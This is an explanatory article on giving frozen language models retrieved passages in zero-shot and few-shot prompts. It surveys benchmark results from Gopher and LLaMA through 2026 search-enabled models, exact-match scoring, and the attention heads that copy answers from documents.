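# Zero-shot prompting with retrieved evidence: what in-context learning can and cannot do with documents

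## What does it mean to give a frozen model retrieved evidence?

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Chatbots and question-answering systems built on language models write their answers this way.

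The model's weights and the prompt determine those probabilities. The weights are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. The prompt is all the text before the answer, including any instructions, examples, documents and the question itself. The weights stay the same from one user to the next, while a prompt affects only the answer that follows it. A frozen model has already been trained, and nobody changes its weights while it is in use.

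A fact in a model's answer can come from the weights, as parametric knowledge learned from the training text, or from the prompt. To supply retrieved evidence, a search component called the retriever finds passages that seem relevant to the question, and a program adds them to the prompt. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the practical reasons for doing this in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. People can inspect a collection of text, correct it, or replace it with a newer one, none of which is easy with weights.

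The same paper calls a task knowledge-intensive if nobody would expect a person to do it without looking something up. *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) collects eleven datasets of such tasks and ties them all to one copy of Wikipedia, with 5.9 million articles. In fact-checking, the system must label a claim as supported or refuted. In question answering, it must give a short answer to a question, often a real search query, though some questions call for an explanation of a paragraph or more. For each item, the benchmark also records its "provenance", the Wikipedia passages that contain the evidence.

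### From search to answer

Suppose someone asks which city hosted the 2017 Chess World Cup. A zero-shot prompt, meaning one without solved examples, could look like this:

```
Answer the question from the passages below.

Passage 1: The 2017 Chess World Cup took place in Tbilisi,
Georgia. Levon Aronian won it.

Passage 2: Aronian won his first Chess World Cup in 2005,
in Khanty-Mansiysk, Russia.

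Question: Which city hosted the 2017 Chess World Cup?
Answer:
```

The retriever, not the language model, chooses the two passages. It takes the question and searches a collection of text already split into passages; Lewis and colleagues used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia in 21 million chunks of 100 words. Some retrievers, such as the widely used BM25, score a passage by the words it shares with the question. Others use neural networks to turn the question and every passage into vectors (lists of numbers), and score a passage by the inner product of its vector with the question's. Either way, ordinary code then inserts the highest-scoring passages into the template.

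Then the model processes the whole prompt and computes probabilities for the token after "Answer:". With Passage 1 in the prompt, the first token of "Tbilisi" should get a high probability. The software appends the chosen token and repeats the process until the model produces a token that marks the end. The weights don't change, so if the same question comes tomorrow without the passages, the model can use only what it learned in training.

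Passage 2 is a distractor. It is about the right contest in the wrong year, and it mentions a city that would be a plausible wrong answer. Retrievers often return such passages because they score passages by resemblance to the question, and a passage can resemble a question without answering it. In *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023) print a sample prompt containing the question of who got the first Nobel Prize in physics. The passages above the question are about the literature and medicine prizes, and the lines reproduced in the paper don't name a physics laureate.

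The few-shot version of the prompt puts solved examples ahead of the real question:

```
Evidence: In the novel Life of Pi, a boy shares a lifeboat
with a Bengal tiger called Richard Parker.
Question: What is the tiger's name in Life of Pi?
Answer: Richard Parker

Evidence: Starbucks first sold shares to the public in June 1992.
Question: When did Starbucks go public?
Answer: June 1992

Evidence: The 2017 Chess World Cup took place in Tbilisi,
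Georgia. Levon Aronian won it.
Question: Which city hosted the 2017 Chess World Cup?
Answer:
```

This follows the format of *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering* (Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2022), which puts fifteen such examples in each prompt. The prompt has no instruction line, so the examples show the model that the answer comes from the evidence and should be only a name or a date.

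### The formula

A language model gives a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on what came before:

```
p(x_1, …, x_n) = ∏ p_θ(x_i | x_<i)
```

Ram and colleagues add retrieval with one change:

```
p(x_1, …, x_n) = ∏ p_θ(x_i | [R(x_<i); x_<i])
```

Here x_i is the token at position i, x_<i is all the text before it, and R(x_<i) is what the retriever returns when that text is the search query. The square brackets with a semicolon mean concatenation, which places one string directly in front of another. The vertical bar means "given", ∏ means "multiply over all positions from 1 to n", and θ stands for the weights.

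Both lines use the same θ. Retrieval changes only the text to the right of the bar, so any difference between an answer with documents and one without comes from the added text. In the paper's example, the unfinished sentence is about the 2022 football World Cup, the last with 32 teams "before the increase to". The retriever finds a sentence about the 2026 tournament expanding to 48 teams, the program puts it in front of the unfinished sentence, and the model continues with "48".

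Applying the formula literally means searching before every token. This takes a lot of computation, because the model must also reprocess the prompt whenever the document changes. For running text, Ram and colleagues searched once every four tokens, using the last 32 tokens as the query. For a short question, one search is normal, so R returns the same passages for every token of the answer. The prompt also has to fit the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take in. When it didn't fit, Ram and colleagues cut tokens from the beginning of x and kept the document.

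*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and showed that it could do many tasks from an instruction and a few examples, with no further training. Its 2,048-token window usually had room for 10 to 100 examples. The same year, Lewis and colleagues built one of the first trained retrieval-augmented generators and gave the method its name. They trained a retriever together with a generator of only 400 million weights. Their system computes the probability of an answer separately for each retrieved passage, then adds these up, weighting each by the retriever's probability for that passage. Training therefore pushes the retriever towards passages that make right answers more likely. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, this smaller system got 44.5% right with documents, while GPT-3 got 29.9% with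 examples but no documents. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, GPT-3 was ahead, 71.2% to 68.0%. Also in 2020, Petroni and others tried retrieved text with a pretrained model and no supervised training, in work that *Lost in the Middle* (2023) lists among the first of its kind. Lazaridou and colleagues put Google results into the few-shot prompt of a large frozen model in 2022, and in 2023 Ram and colleagues used retrieved text without the examples.

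### Two terms with more than one meaning

"Zero-shot" can mean that the prompt contains no solved examples or that the model has had no training on the task. Brown and colleagues noted that earlier writers had used "zero-shot transfer" for methods that didn't update the weights but often put demonstrations in the prompt. So they named each setting by its number of demonstrations: zero-shot, one-shot or few-shot. Petroni and colleagues still use "zero-shot" in the training sense, for datasets that come without training examples.

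For prompts with documents, it is most useful to define "zero-shot" as having no solved examples in the prompt, even if the prompt contains twenty passages. The term can also mean that the model was never trained to answer from documents, which is worth checking before comparing results. The models that Ram and colleagues tested on questions were zero-shot in both senses. An assistant fine-tuned on thousands of document-based questions is zero-shot only in the first sense, when its prompt has no solved examples.

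The meaning of "in-context learning" has drifted further. Brown and colleagues used it to mean giving the model an instruction, some demonstrations or both, and having it complete further instances of the task. They deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task at that moment or recognizes one from its training. According to *The Prompt Report* (2024), practitioners often reserve the term for cases where the model seems to learn something new. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses it for any case in which earlier text helps predict later text, from working out what a pronoun refers to to using new information flexibly. It treats learning from solved examples as one fairly narrow part of this range. By that definition, taking "Tbilisi" from a passage is in-context learning.

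Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who built the CL-bench benchmark, use "in-context learning" to mean picking up a task's format from a few examples. They separately define "context learning" as acquiring knowledge that was absent from training and applying it, for instance reading the laws and precedents of an invented country and then deciding cases under them.

In-context learning, broadly defined, is any change in a model's behavior that comes from the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. This definition is easier to work with than a narrower one, and it makes context learning a demanding form of in-context learning. But Lampinen and colleagues point out that most theory and most studies of mechanism deal with learning from examples. An explanation of how a model infers an English-to-French pattern from three word pairs may not explain how it uses a paragraph about chess.

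### Closed-book, retrieved and gold evidence

Experiments on documents in prompts use three conditions. In the closed-book condition, the prompt contains no documents. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) introduced the name for a test of how much knowledge a model stores in its weights. In the retrieved condition, the prompt contains whatever a retriever found. In the gold condition, it contains passages that people or a checking procedure have confirmed to include the information needed to answer the question. Lazaridou and colleagues ran all three on the same frozen model. They made the closed-book prompts by deleting the evidence lines from the few-shot prompts, so the questions and worked answers stayed the same.

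- **Closed-book against gold** measures what reading adds when search cannot fail.
- **Gold against retrieved** measures what search errors cost, both the missing passages and the distractors that come in their place.
- **Closed-book against retrieved** gives the net effect of the whole system, which is what someone deciding whether to build it needs to know. It can be negative.

*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) reports results for nanochat, a family of small models whose training text is entirely public, so questions could be sorted by whether their answers appeared in that text. On questions whose answers did appear, the best model got 16.7% right with no document. It got 51.2% right when given a 200-word extract from its training text that contained the answer, and 72.1% when given the paragraph that the question's author had originally been looking at.

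Both passages count as gold, yet results with them differ by 21 points. A passage may contain an answer and still be a poor source for it, so the label "gold" needs a description of how the passages were chosen. The label is even less reliable for long answers. When Petroni and colleagues asked annotators whether given passages held enough evidence, agreement was 0.3 for short factual questions and 0.1 for long explanatory ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

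Even in the gold condition, where the model is given the original paragraph, its weights still affect its answers. The same nanochat model scored 72.1% on questions whose answers had appeared in its training text and 61.0% on questions whose answers hadn't. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the prompt complement each other, but part of the gap comes from how they scored the answers.

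### Exact match

Most of the percentages above are exact-match scores. The standard form comes from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. An answer gets 1 if it is identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and 0 otherwise. The score is the average over all questions.

Under exact match, if the reference is "Tbilisi", then "Tbilisi." scores 1 and "the city of Tbilisi" scores 0. Human answers on SQuAD scored only 77.0% on exact match, mostly because of an extra or missing word, but 86.8% on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. *CLEV* (2025) reports that exact match also underestimates the overall accuracy of answers written by language models, though human judges usually agree with the matches it does find.

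Two remedies are common. Gu and colleagues use a looser exact match, which accepts any output that contains a reference answer. This allows for answers written as full sentences, but it would also accept "either Tbilisi or Khanty-Mansiysk". The other remedy is to have a second language model compare the answer with the reference. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) does this because string comparison would treat "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" as different answers.

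The choice of scoring method matters more for some comparisons than for others. Gu and colleagues scored the same outputs by exact match and with a judging model. Moving from closed-book to the original paragraph raised the score by 55 points under both methods. The gap between answers inside and outside the training text was 11 points under exact match but 4 under the judging model. A likely reason is that a question counted as "inside" only if its answer appeared word for word in the training text. Long and oddly phrased answers would fail that check more often, and a model is also least likely to reproduce them exactly.

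## How much do documents help a model never trained to use them?

Before 2022, the best systems for answering questions from retrieved passages were trained on thousands of solved examples. Lazaridou and colleagues tried to get a similar benefit by prompting Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, without changing its weights.

The researchers sent each question to Google word for word, took the top 20 pages and cut them into paragraphs of six sentences. They ranked the paragraphs by a word-matching score and gave the best 50 to the model, Gopher. Its context window held only 2,048 tokens, so each prompt contained the fifteen solved examples and one paragraph. Gopher wrote four answers for each paragraph, 200 in all, and a program then picked one.

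The simplest rule picks the answer to which Gopher assigned the highest probability. A better rule also uses other probabilities, such as how likely the question is, given the paragraph and the proposed answer. For example, if the paragraph is about the 2005 Chess World Cup and the proposed answer is Khanty-Mansiysk, a question about the 2017 contest is unlikely, which counts against that answer. A smaller model from the same family, with 7 billion weights, computed these extra probabilities.

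| Condition | Exact match on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| Closed-book | 25.8 |
| Google, most probable answer | 32.7 |
| Google, combined scores | 38.4 |
| Best trained system at the time | 51.4 |
| Gold evidence | 61.7 |

The closed-book and gold conditions were also given 200 tries per question to keep the comparison fair. With one paragraph and one try, search raised the score only from 21.7 to 23.1, so most of the benefit came from trying many paragraphs and choosing well among the answers.

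Search did fairly well. For 85% of the questions, at least one of the 50 paragraphs contained a correct answer. If the program had always picked such a paragraph when there was one, and Gopher had read it as well as it read gold evidence, the score would have been about 0.85 × 61.7, or 52. By this rough estimate, missing passages lowered the score by about 9 points and bad selection by about 14. Even with the gold passage in the prompt, Gopher fell another 38 points short of a perfect score, partly because exact match is strict. The estimate slightly overstates how well search did, because a paragraph can contain the right name without supporting the answer.

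Choosing an answer was hard partly because Gopher copied so readily from the paragraph it was given. Its answer appeared there 89% of the time, whether or not the paragraph was good. When the program chose by answer probability alone, adding more paragraphs eventually lowered the score. Lazaridou and colleagues suspect that the model gives high probability to wrong answers if they appear in the text it is given.

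The method helped less on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. The retrieved paragraphs contained the answer only 55.5% of the time, and the score rose from 21.2 to 30.3. On 80 questions about facts from 2021 onwards, after Gopher's training text ended, search raised the score from 15.8 to 22.4. On Natural Questions, the 7-billion-weight model given five Google paragraphs per question beat Gopher answering without documents, though Gopher is forty times its size.

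### One passage and no examples

Ram and colleagues took away the solved examples and mostly measured something more basic than question answering: how well a model predicts ordinary text. Their measure, with one fresh passage every four tokens, was perplexity:

```
perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(x_i | x_<i) )
```

The sum runs over all n words of the text, and p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing evenly among 20 words each time.

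On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, retrieval lowered the perplexity of GPT-2 XL from 20.0 to 16.6, which means the typical probability of the correct next word rose from 5% to 6%. Retrieval helped more than doubling the model's size. GPT-2 L, which has half as many weights as GPT-2 XL, reached 18.1 with retrieval, better than GPT-2 XL's 20.0 without it.

Stronger models gained less. LLaMA-7B improved by 11%, from 9.9 to 8.8, while LLaMA-33B improved by only 3%, from 6.3 to 6.1. Wikipedia was in LLaMA's training text but not in GPT-2's. The larger LLaMA may have memorized more of the articles, which would leave less for a retrieved passage to add.

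For question answering, Ram and colleagues put two passages into a zero-shot prompt. These are the exact-match scores:

| Model | Natural Questions, closed-book | With passages | TriviaQA, closed-book | With passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 10.3 | 28.0 | 47.5 | 56.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 12.0 | 31.0 | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| LLaMA-33B | 13.7 | 32.3 | 58.3 | 62.7 |

On TriviaQA, the gain from adding passages falls by about half as the model grows, from 8.5 points to 4.4. On Natural Questions, it stays at 18 or 19 points for all three sizes, and the smallest model with passages scores twice as high as the largest without them. These results were good evidence that a frozen model can use documents without training or examples, but the 18-point gain probably overstates how much information the passages added.

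### Averaging over passages

Lazaridou and colleagues chose among finished answers, and Ram and colleagues put both passages into one prompt. In *REPLUG* (2024), Shi, Min and colleagues ran the model once per passage and averaged its predictions for each token:

```
p(y | x, D) = Σ λ(d, x) · p(y | d, x)

λ(d, x) = exp(s(d, x)) / Σ exp(s(d', x))
```

Here x is the question and any part of the answer written so far, D is the set of retrieved passages, and y is a possible next token. s(d, x) is the retriever's similarity score for passage d, a cosine between −1 and 1. The second line turns these scores into weights λ that add up to 1.

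In an example with invented numbers, the two chess passages from earlier have similarities of 0.9 (the 2017 passage) and 0.5 (the 2005 passage), which give weights of about 0.60 and 0.40. With the 2017 passage in the prompt, the model gives "Tbilisi" a probability of 0.90 and "Khanty" 0.02. With the 2005 passage, it gives "Tbilisi" 0.20 and "Khanty" 0.60.

```
Tbilisi:  0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62
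Khanty:   0.60 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.25
```

The program chooses "Tbilisi" and adds it to both prompts before the next step. Because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, one passage's weight can be at most e², or about 7.4, times another's. A distractor therefore keeps a good deal of influence, and the method depends on the model's predictions being less confident when the prompt contains one.

The main advantage is that the context window no longer limits the number of passages, since each gets its own run. But ten passages require ten runs, and the model can't combine facts from different passages because no run contains more than one.

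Adding ten passages per question raised the score of Codex, a 175-billion-weight relative of GPT-3, from 40.6 to 44.7 on Natural Questions and from 73.6 to 76.8 on TriviaQA. Averaging predictions across passages doesn't explain such gains by itself, because random passages made another GPT-3 model's predictions worse. As models grew, the benefit shrank less in the OPT family than in LLaMA. Perplexity improved by 6.9% for the OPT model with 125 million weights and by 5.6% for the one with 66 billion.

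Shi and colleagues also tested LLaMA-13B. Retrieval raised its Natural Questions score from 29.0 to 36.1, a gain of 7 points, whereas Ram and colleagues had found a gain of 19 points for the same model. The methods differ, but most of the discrepancy comes from the closed-book score, which was only 12.0 in Ram and colleagues' test. Only Shi and colleagues put solved examples in the prompt. Without examples, LLaMA probably gave many answers in a form that exact match rejects. A passage can also partly fix this by supplying a short name to copy.

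### Passages that the model writes itself

A higher score with a passage doesn't prove that the passage supplied a missing fact. In *Generate rather than Retrieve*, Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022) found a way to test this, which they call GenRead. They asked InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, to write a background document for each question, then gave the same model that document in a second prompt and had it answer from it. Nothing in the document could come from outside the model's weights.

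| Source of the passage | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 57.5 | 18.6 |
| InstructGPT itself | 28.0 | 59.0 | 24.6 |
| Google | 28.8 | 58.8 | 20.4 |
| DPR, a trained retriever | 29.1 | 53.8 | 20.2 |
| BM25 | 19.7 | 52.2 | 15.8 |

On Natural Questions, passages from Google added 7.9 points and passages the model wrote itself added 7.1. On the other two datasets, the model's own passages did best. So the model could get most of the apparent benefit of retrieval without any new information. Yu and colleagues suggest that writing a document is closer to what the model did in training than answering a bare question, so it brings out more of the knowledge stored in the weights.

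The choice of retriever matters: in the bottom row, BM25's passages lowered the score on all three sets. DPR, which Ram and colleagues used for question answering, had been trained on questions from these same datasets. Their search component was therefore trained for the task, even though their language models were not.

Retrieval is still necessary because a model can't write down facts from after its training and sometimes invents facts, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Retrieved and model-written passages also help with different questions. A smaller reader that Yu and colleagues had trained on Natural Questions scored 50.1 with retrieved passages, 45.6 with written ones and 54.0 with both.

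### Rare facts

Standard question sets are mostly about well-known people and things, which favors a model answering from memory. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built PopQA to cover obscure subjects as well. It has 14,000 questions, such as who directed a given film or which city a given person was born in. For each question, it also records how many views the subject's Wikipedia page gets each month.

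Closed-book accuracy rose with the subject's page views, and larger models were better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. With a retrieved passage, a GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on these questions. GenRead did poorly on them, as one would expect if the model's weights don't contain the fact.

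On the whole set, GPT-3's answers with and without one retrieved passage fell into four groups:

| | Right with passage | Wrong with passage |
|---|---|---|
| **Right closed-book** | 24% | 10% |
| **Wrong closed-book** | 17% | 49% |

The passage changed the model's answer from wrong to right on 17% of questions and from right to wrong on 10%, a net gain of 7 points. It contained the right answer in 88% of the first group and 14% of the second.

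A little algebra shows why popularity matters so much. Let c be the closed-book accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that a passage corrects, and b the share of right answers that it spoils:

```
gain = (1 − c) · f − c · b
```

In the table, c is 0.34, f is 17/66 or about 0.26, and b is 10/34 or about 0.29. If f and b stayed the same, the gain would fall to zero at a closed-book accuracy of 47%, and at 80% retrieval would lower accuracy by 18 points. f and b vary with the question and the retriever, but the pattern matches what Mallen and colleagues saw: retrieval clearly helped with obscure subjects and had little effect or did some harm with famous ones. They therefore retrieved only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold. With GenRead passages for the popular subjects, this method reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points better than any method that treated all questions alike.

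The same reasoning fits the nanochat models of Gu and colleagues, where smaller models remembered less and gained more from an answer passage. But Mallen and colleagues also expected that models of any practical size would remember few rare facts, which now looks too pessimistic. For *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected questions on less common topics whose answers are in Wikipedia, and kept only those that five strong open-weight models had all missed. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of them from memory. Most models still score far lower, and GPT-5 mini got 16.0%, largely because it declined to answer two-thirds of the questions.

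### Models of 2025 and 2026

The experiments with Gopher, GPT-3 and LLaMA are now dated. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) notes that Natural Questions and TriviaQA have become too easy to tell leading models apart. On HotpotQA, Gopher scored 21.2 closed-book and 54.8 with gold evidence. In *DeepStress* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored between 61% and 69% without documents, though the scoring may differ. On BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions take long searches to answer, it scored 2%. How much documents can help therefore depends almost entirely on the questions.

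Developers now also design most models to use a search tool, so few leading models fit the description "never trained to use documents". These models write their own queries and often search several times. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, they averaged between three and five searches per question. Comparing results with and without search now measures the combined effect of the documents, the model's training to use search, and the queries it writes.

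Three studies from October 2026 made such comparisons. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) used questions whose answers change over time. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions from the news of 17 and 18 November 2025, which as far as they knew was later than the models' training text. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) has 250 questions about fusion research.

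| Questions | Model | Closed-book | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing facts (Hu and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | 48.6 | 70.1 | 21.5 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0 | 64.6 | 30.6 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4 | 49.3 | 22.9 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 15.3 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| Two days' news (Pathirage and Srijomkwan) | GPT-5 mini | 37 | 83 | 46 |
| | Grok 4 Fast | 24 | 83 | 59 |
| Fusion research (*Assessing Language Models*) | Gemma 4 | 34.7 | 48.5 | 13.8 |
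| | GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 0.7 |

For strong models, search adds 20 to 30 points on facts that change and about 50 on news from after training. It can add almost nothing on facts that everyone knows, since all five models that Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested answered at least 98.5% of such questions without searching.

GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing on fusion either, although its score was far from perfect. It scored 64.5 with a second search system, so the lack of improvement wasn't due to one tool. More documents apparently would not have fixed its remaining errors. Gemma 4, which knew less about the subject, made fewer serious physics errors once it had documents.

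Gemma's two results also show that a model with little knowledge of a subject won't necessarily gain much from documents. On changing facts, it had the most room to improve of the models in the table but gained only 2 points. With the smaller Gopher models, a program did the searching and the model only had to read a paragraph. In the test on changing facts, the model had to work out what to search for and which of several conflicting pages was still true. It also has to decide to search. Mistral Small got 38 of 39 news questions right when it searched, but it didn't search on 152 others and scored only 42% overall.

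Good search narrows the differences between models. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, 15 models scored between 16% and 76% when answering from memory, but between 60% and 84% with a search tool. A model's memory therefore seems to matter much less once it can look things up. The two ranges come from different sets of questions, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't show how much any one model gained from search.

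Two recent papers disagree about where the remaining errors come from. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) compares prompts that contain the right article among 20 distractors with prompts filled by a search over 609 articles. Both leading commercial models and open-weight models answered more accurately when the right article was guaranteed to be in the prompt. Hu and colleagues found that in most failures of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models had the necessary evidence and still gave the wrong answer. The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. In a fixed collection of articles, finding the right one may be the main difficulty. When the facts keep changing, the search returns old and new versions of the same fact together, and the model has to tell them apart.

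## What happens inside the model when it answers from a document?

A model can answer that the 2017 Chess World Cup was held in Tbilisi if its prompt includes a passage with that fact, even if it never learned the fact in training. Information from the passage has to reach the end of the prompt, where the model computes the next token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention moves this information.

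A transformer turns each token into a vector, and a stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and then a feed-forward network processes each vector separately. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last token's vector after the top layer.

### Attention

Each layer contains several attention heads, which run side by side. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, has 1,024 of them in all. A head computes three new vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it scores every token up to that point by the inner product of the current token's query and the other token's key. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to average the values:

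```
share_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q · k_m / √d)

output = Σ share_j · v_j
```

Here q is the current token's query, k_j and v_j are the key and value of token j, and d is the number of entries in a key. The sums run over all tokens up to and including the current one.

In an example with invented numbers, the tokens are "Tbilisi", "hosted" and "city". The head is updating "city", whose query is (2, 0, 1, 0). Each key has four entries, so √d is 2.

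| Token | Key | q · k | q · k / 2 | exp | Share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| hosted | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |
| city | (0, 0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |

The output is 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 10) + 0.09 × (0, 0) = (6.7, 2.4), which comes mostly from "Tbilisi". The model transforms this output and adds it to the vector for "city".

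The weights fix how an attention head computes queries, keys and values, but the share of attention each token gets depends on the prompt. A frozen model can therefore take information from a document written after its training.

A large share of attention is only correlational evidence that a head matters for the answer, because other heads may supply the same information or later layers may make little use of it. To test a head's effect, researchers switch it off, for instance by replacing its output with zeros or an average, and run the model again. If the answers get worse, that is causal evidence that the head contributes to them.

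### Induction heads

Suppose the question is about the 2005 contest, and the model has just written "Khanty". In the passage, "Khanty" comes right before "-Mansiysk", so the same continuation is likely here. An induction head raises the probability of whatever followed the current token earlier in the prompt. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how it does this with the help of another head in an earlier layer:

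1. The earlier head gives most of its attention to the token just before the current one. At "-Mansiysk" in the passage, it adds information about "Khanty" to the vector for "-Mansiysk".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the "Khanty" that the model has just written. This query matches the key of "-Mansiysk", which now contains information about "Khanty".
3. The induction head copies information from "-Mansiysk" to the end of the text, which raises that token's probability.

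*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers because the new "Khanty" and the old "-Mansiysk" share no information at first. The rule works for any pair of tokens, so researchers can identify induction heads by showing the model a random sequence twice.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. Early on, induction heads appeared suddenly, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers changed the design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement's timing changed too. In small models, switching the heads off removed much of the benefit of earlier text. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex but based on the same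 principle.

Literal copying can't be the whole explanation. In the few-shot prompt about the 2017 contest, "Richard" and "June" each followed an earlier "Answer:". A head that only repeated what came after "Answer:" would make those two words more likely than "Tbilisi". Olsson and colleagues suggested that similar heads match tokens that are alike rather than identical, and that these heads might account for most in-context learning in large models.

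Later work disputes this for prompts with solved examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. A function-vector head's output represents the task that the examples demonstrate, such as naming a country's capital. To find these heads, the researchers recorded each head's average output on prompts with ten correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced the head's output with the recorded average, and checked whether the right answer became more likely.

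Switching off function-vector heads sharply lowered few-shot accuracy. Some heads are both function-vector heads and induction heads, so Yin and Steinhardt also switched off only the induction heads that weren't among the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this lowered accuracy about as little as switching off random heads. Olsson and colleagues had used a different measure, which was how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th. In all but the smallest models, that measure depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads.

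Induction heads may still matter for some tasks with examples. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that blocking the induction pattern in 1% of Llama-3-8B's induction heads lowered its scores on pattern-completion tasks about as much as switching those heads off entirely. Yin and Steinhardt think earlier studies of this type credited induction heads with effects that came from heads doing both jobs.

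### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a "needle in a haystack" test to find the heads that copy from documents. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked models about it. One such sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. They chose questions that the models couldn't answer from memory.

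A head copies a token if, as the model writes that token, the head gives its largest share of attention to the same token in the hidden sentence. The retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that the head copies:

```
retrieval score of head h = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|
```

Here k is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence, and g_h is the set of tokens that head h copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and counted any head with an average above 0.1 as a retrieval head.

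Only about 3% to 6% of heads met this low threshold, and fewer than 5% scored above 0.5. Between 45% and 73% never copied anything. The proportions were similar across four families of models, most with 6 to 34 billion weights.

The score is correlational, so Wu and colleagues tested the heads' effect by switching them off. Without the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the test. Switching off 50 random heads did much less damage. When only the strongest retrieval heads were off, the answers were incomplete and mentioned the sandwich but not the park. With more of them off, the models wrote fluent sentences with invented content, such as a recommendation to visit the Golden Gate Bridge.

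Models also gave invented answers when no heads were turned off. In those cases, the retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, as attention heads often do when nothing else matches. In other errors, the retrieval heads were active but copied from the wrong part of the text.

A chat model has largely the same retrieval heads as the base model it came from. Across heads, the correlation between the two models' scores was above 0.8. This may help explain how the frozen models in Ram and colleagues' tests could use passages without being trained to do so.

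Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, studied when these heads form. They trained models with 600 million weights, first on sequences of 4,096 tokens and then on sequences of 262,144. Depending on the design, between 57% and 96% of the final retrieval heads had already formed by the end of training on the shorter sequences. But a tenth of the early training text resembled instruction-tuning data, so the heads may not come from ordinary text alone.

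### Finding text without copying it

The retrieval score misses any attention head that finds relevant text without reproducing it. For example, the model must connect "hosted" in the question about the contest to "took place in" in the passage before it can copy the city's name, "Tbilisi".

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore scored heads by their attention while the model processes the question, before it writes an answer. A head's score is the average share of attention from the question's tokens to the gold passages. Seventy questions about long texts were enough to identify the best heads.

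In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 query-focused heads were also among the top 32 retrieval heads. Switching off those 32 query-focused heads, about 3% of the total, made the model fail the hidden-sentence test almost completely. Switching off the top 32 retrieval heads did much less harm, even though researchers had used that test to find them. So finding the right text seems at least as important as copying it, though this comparison comes from small models.

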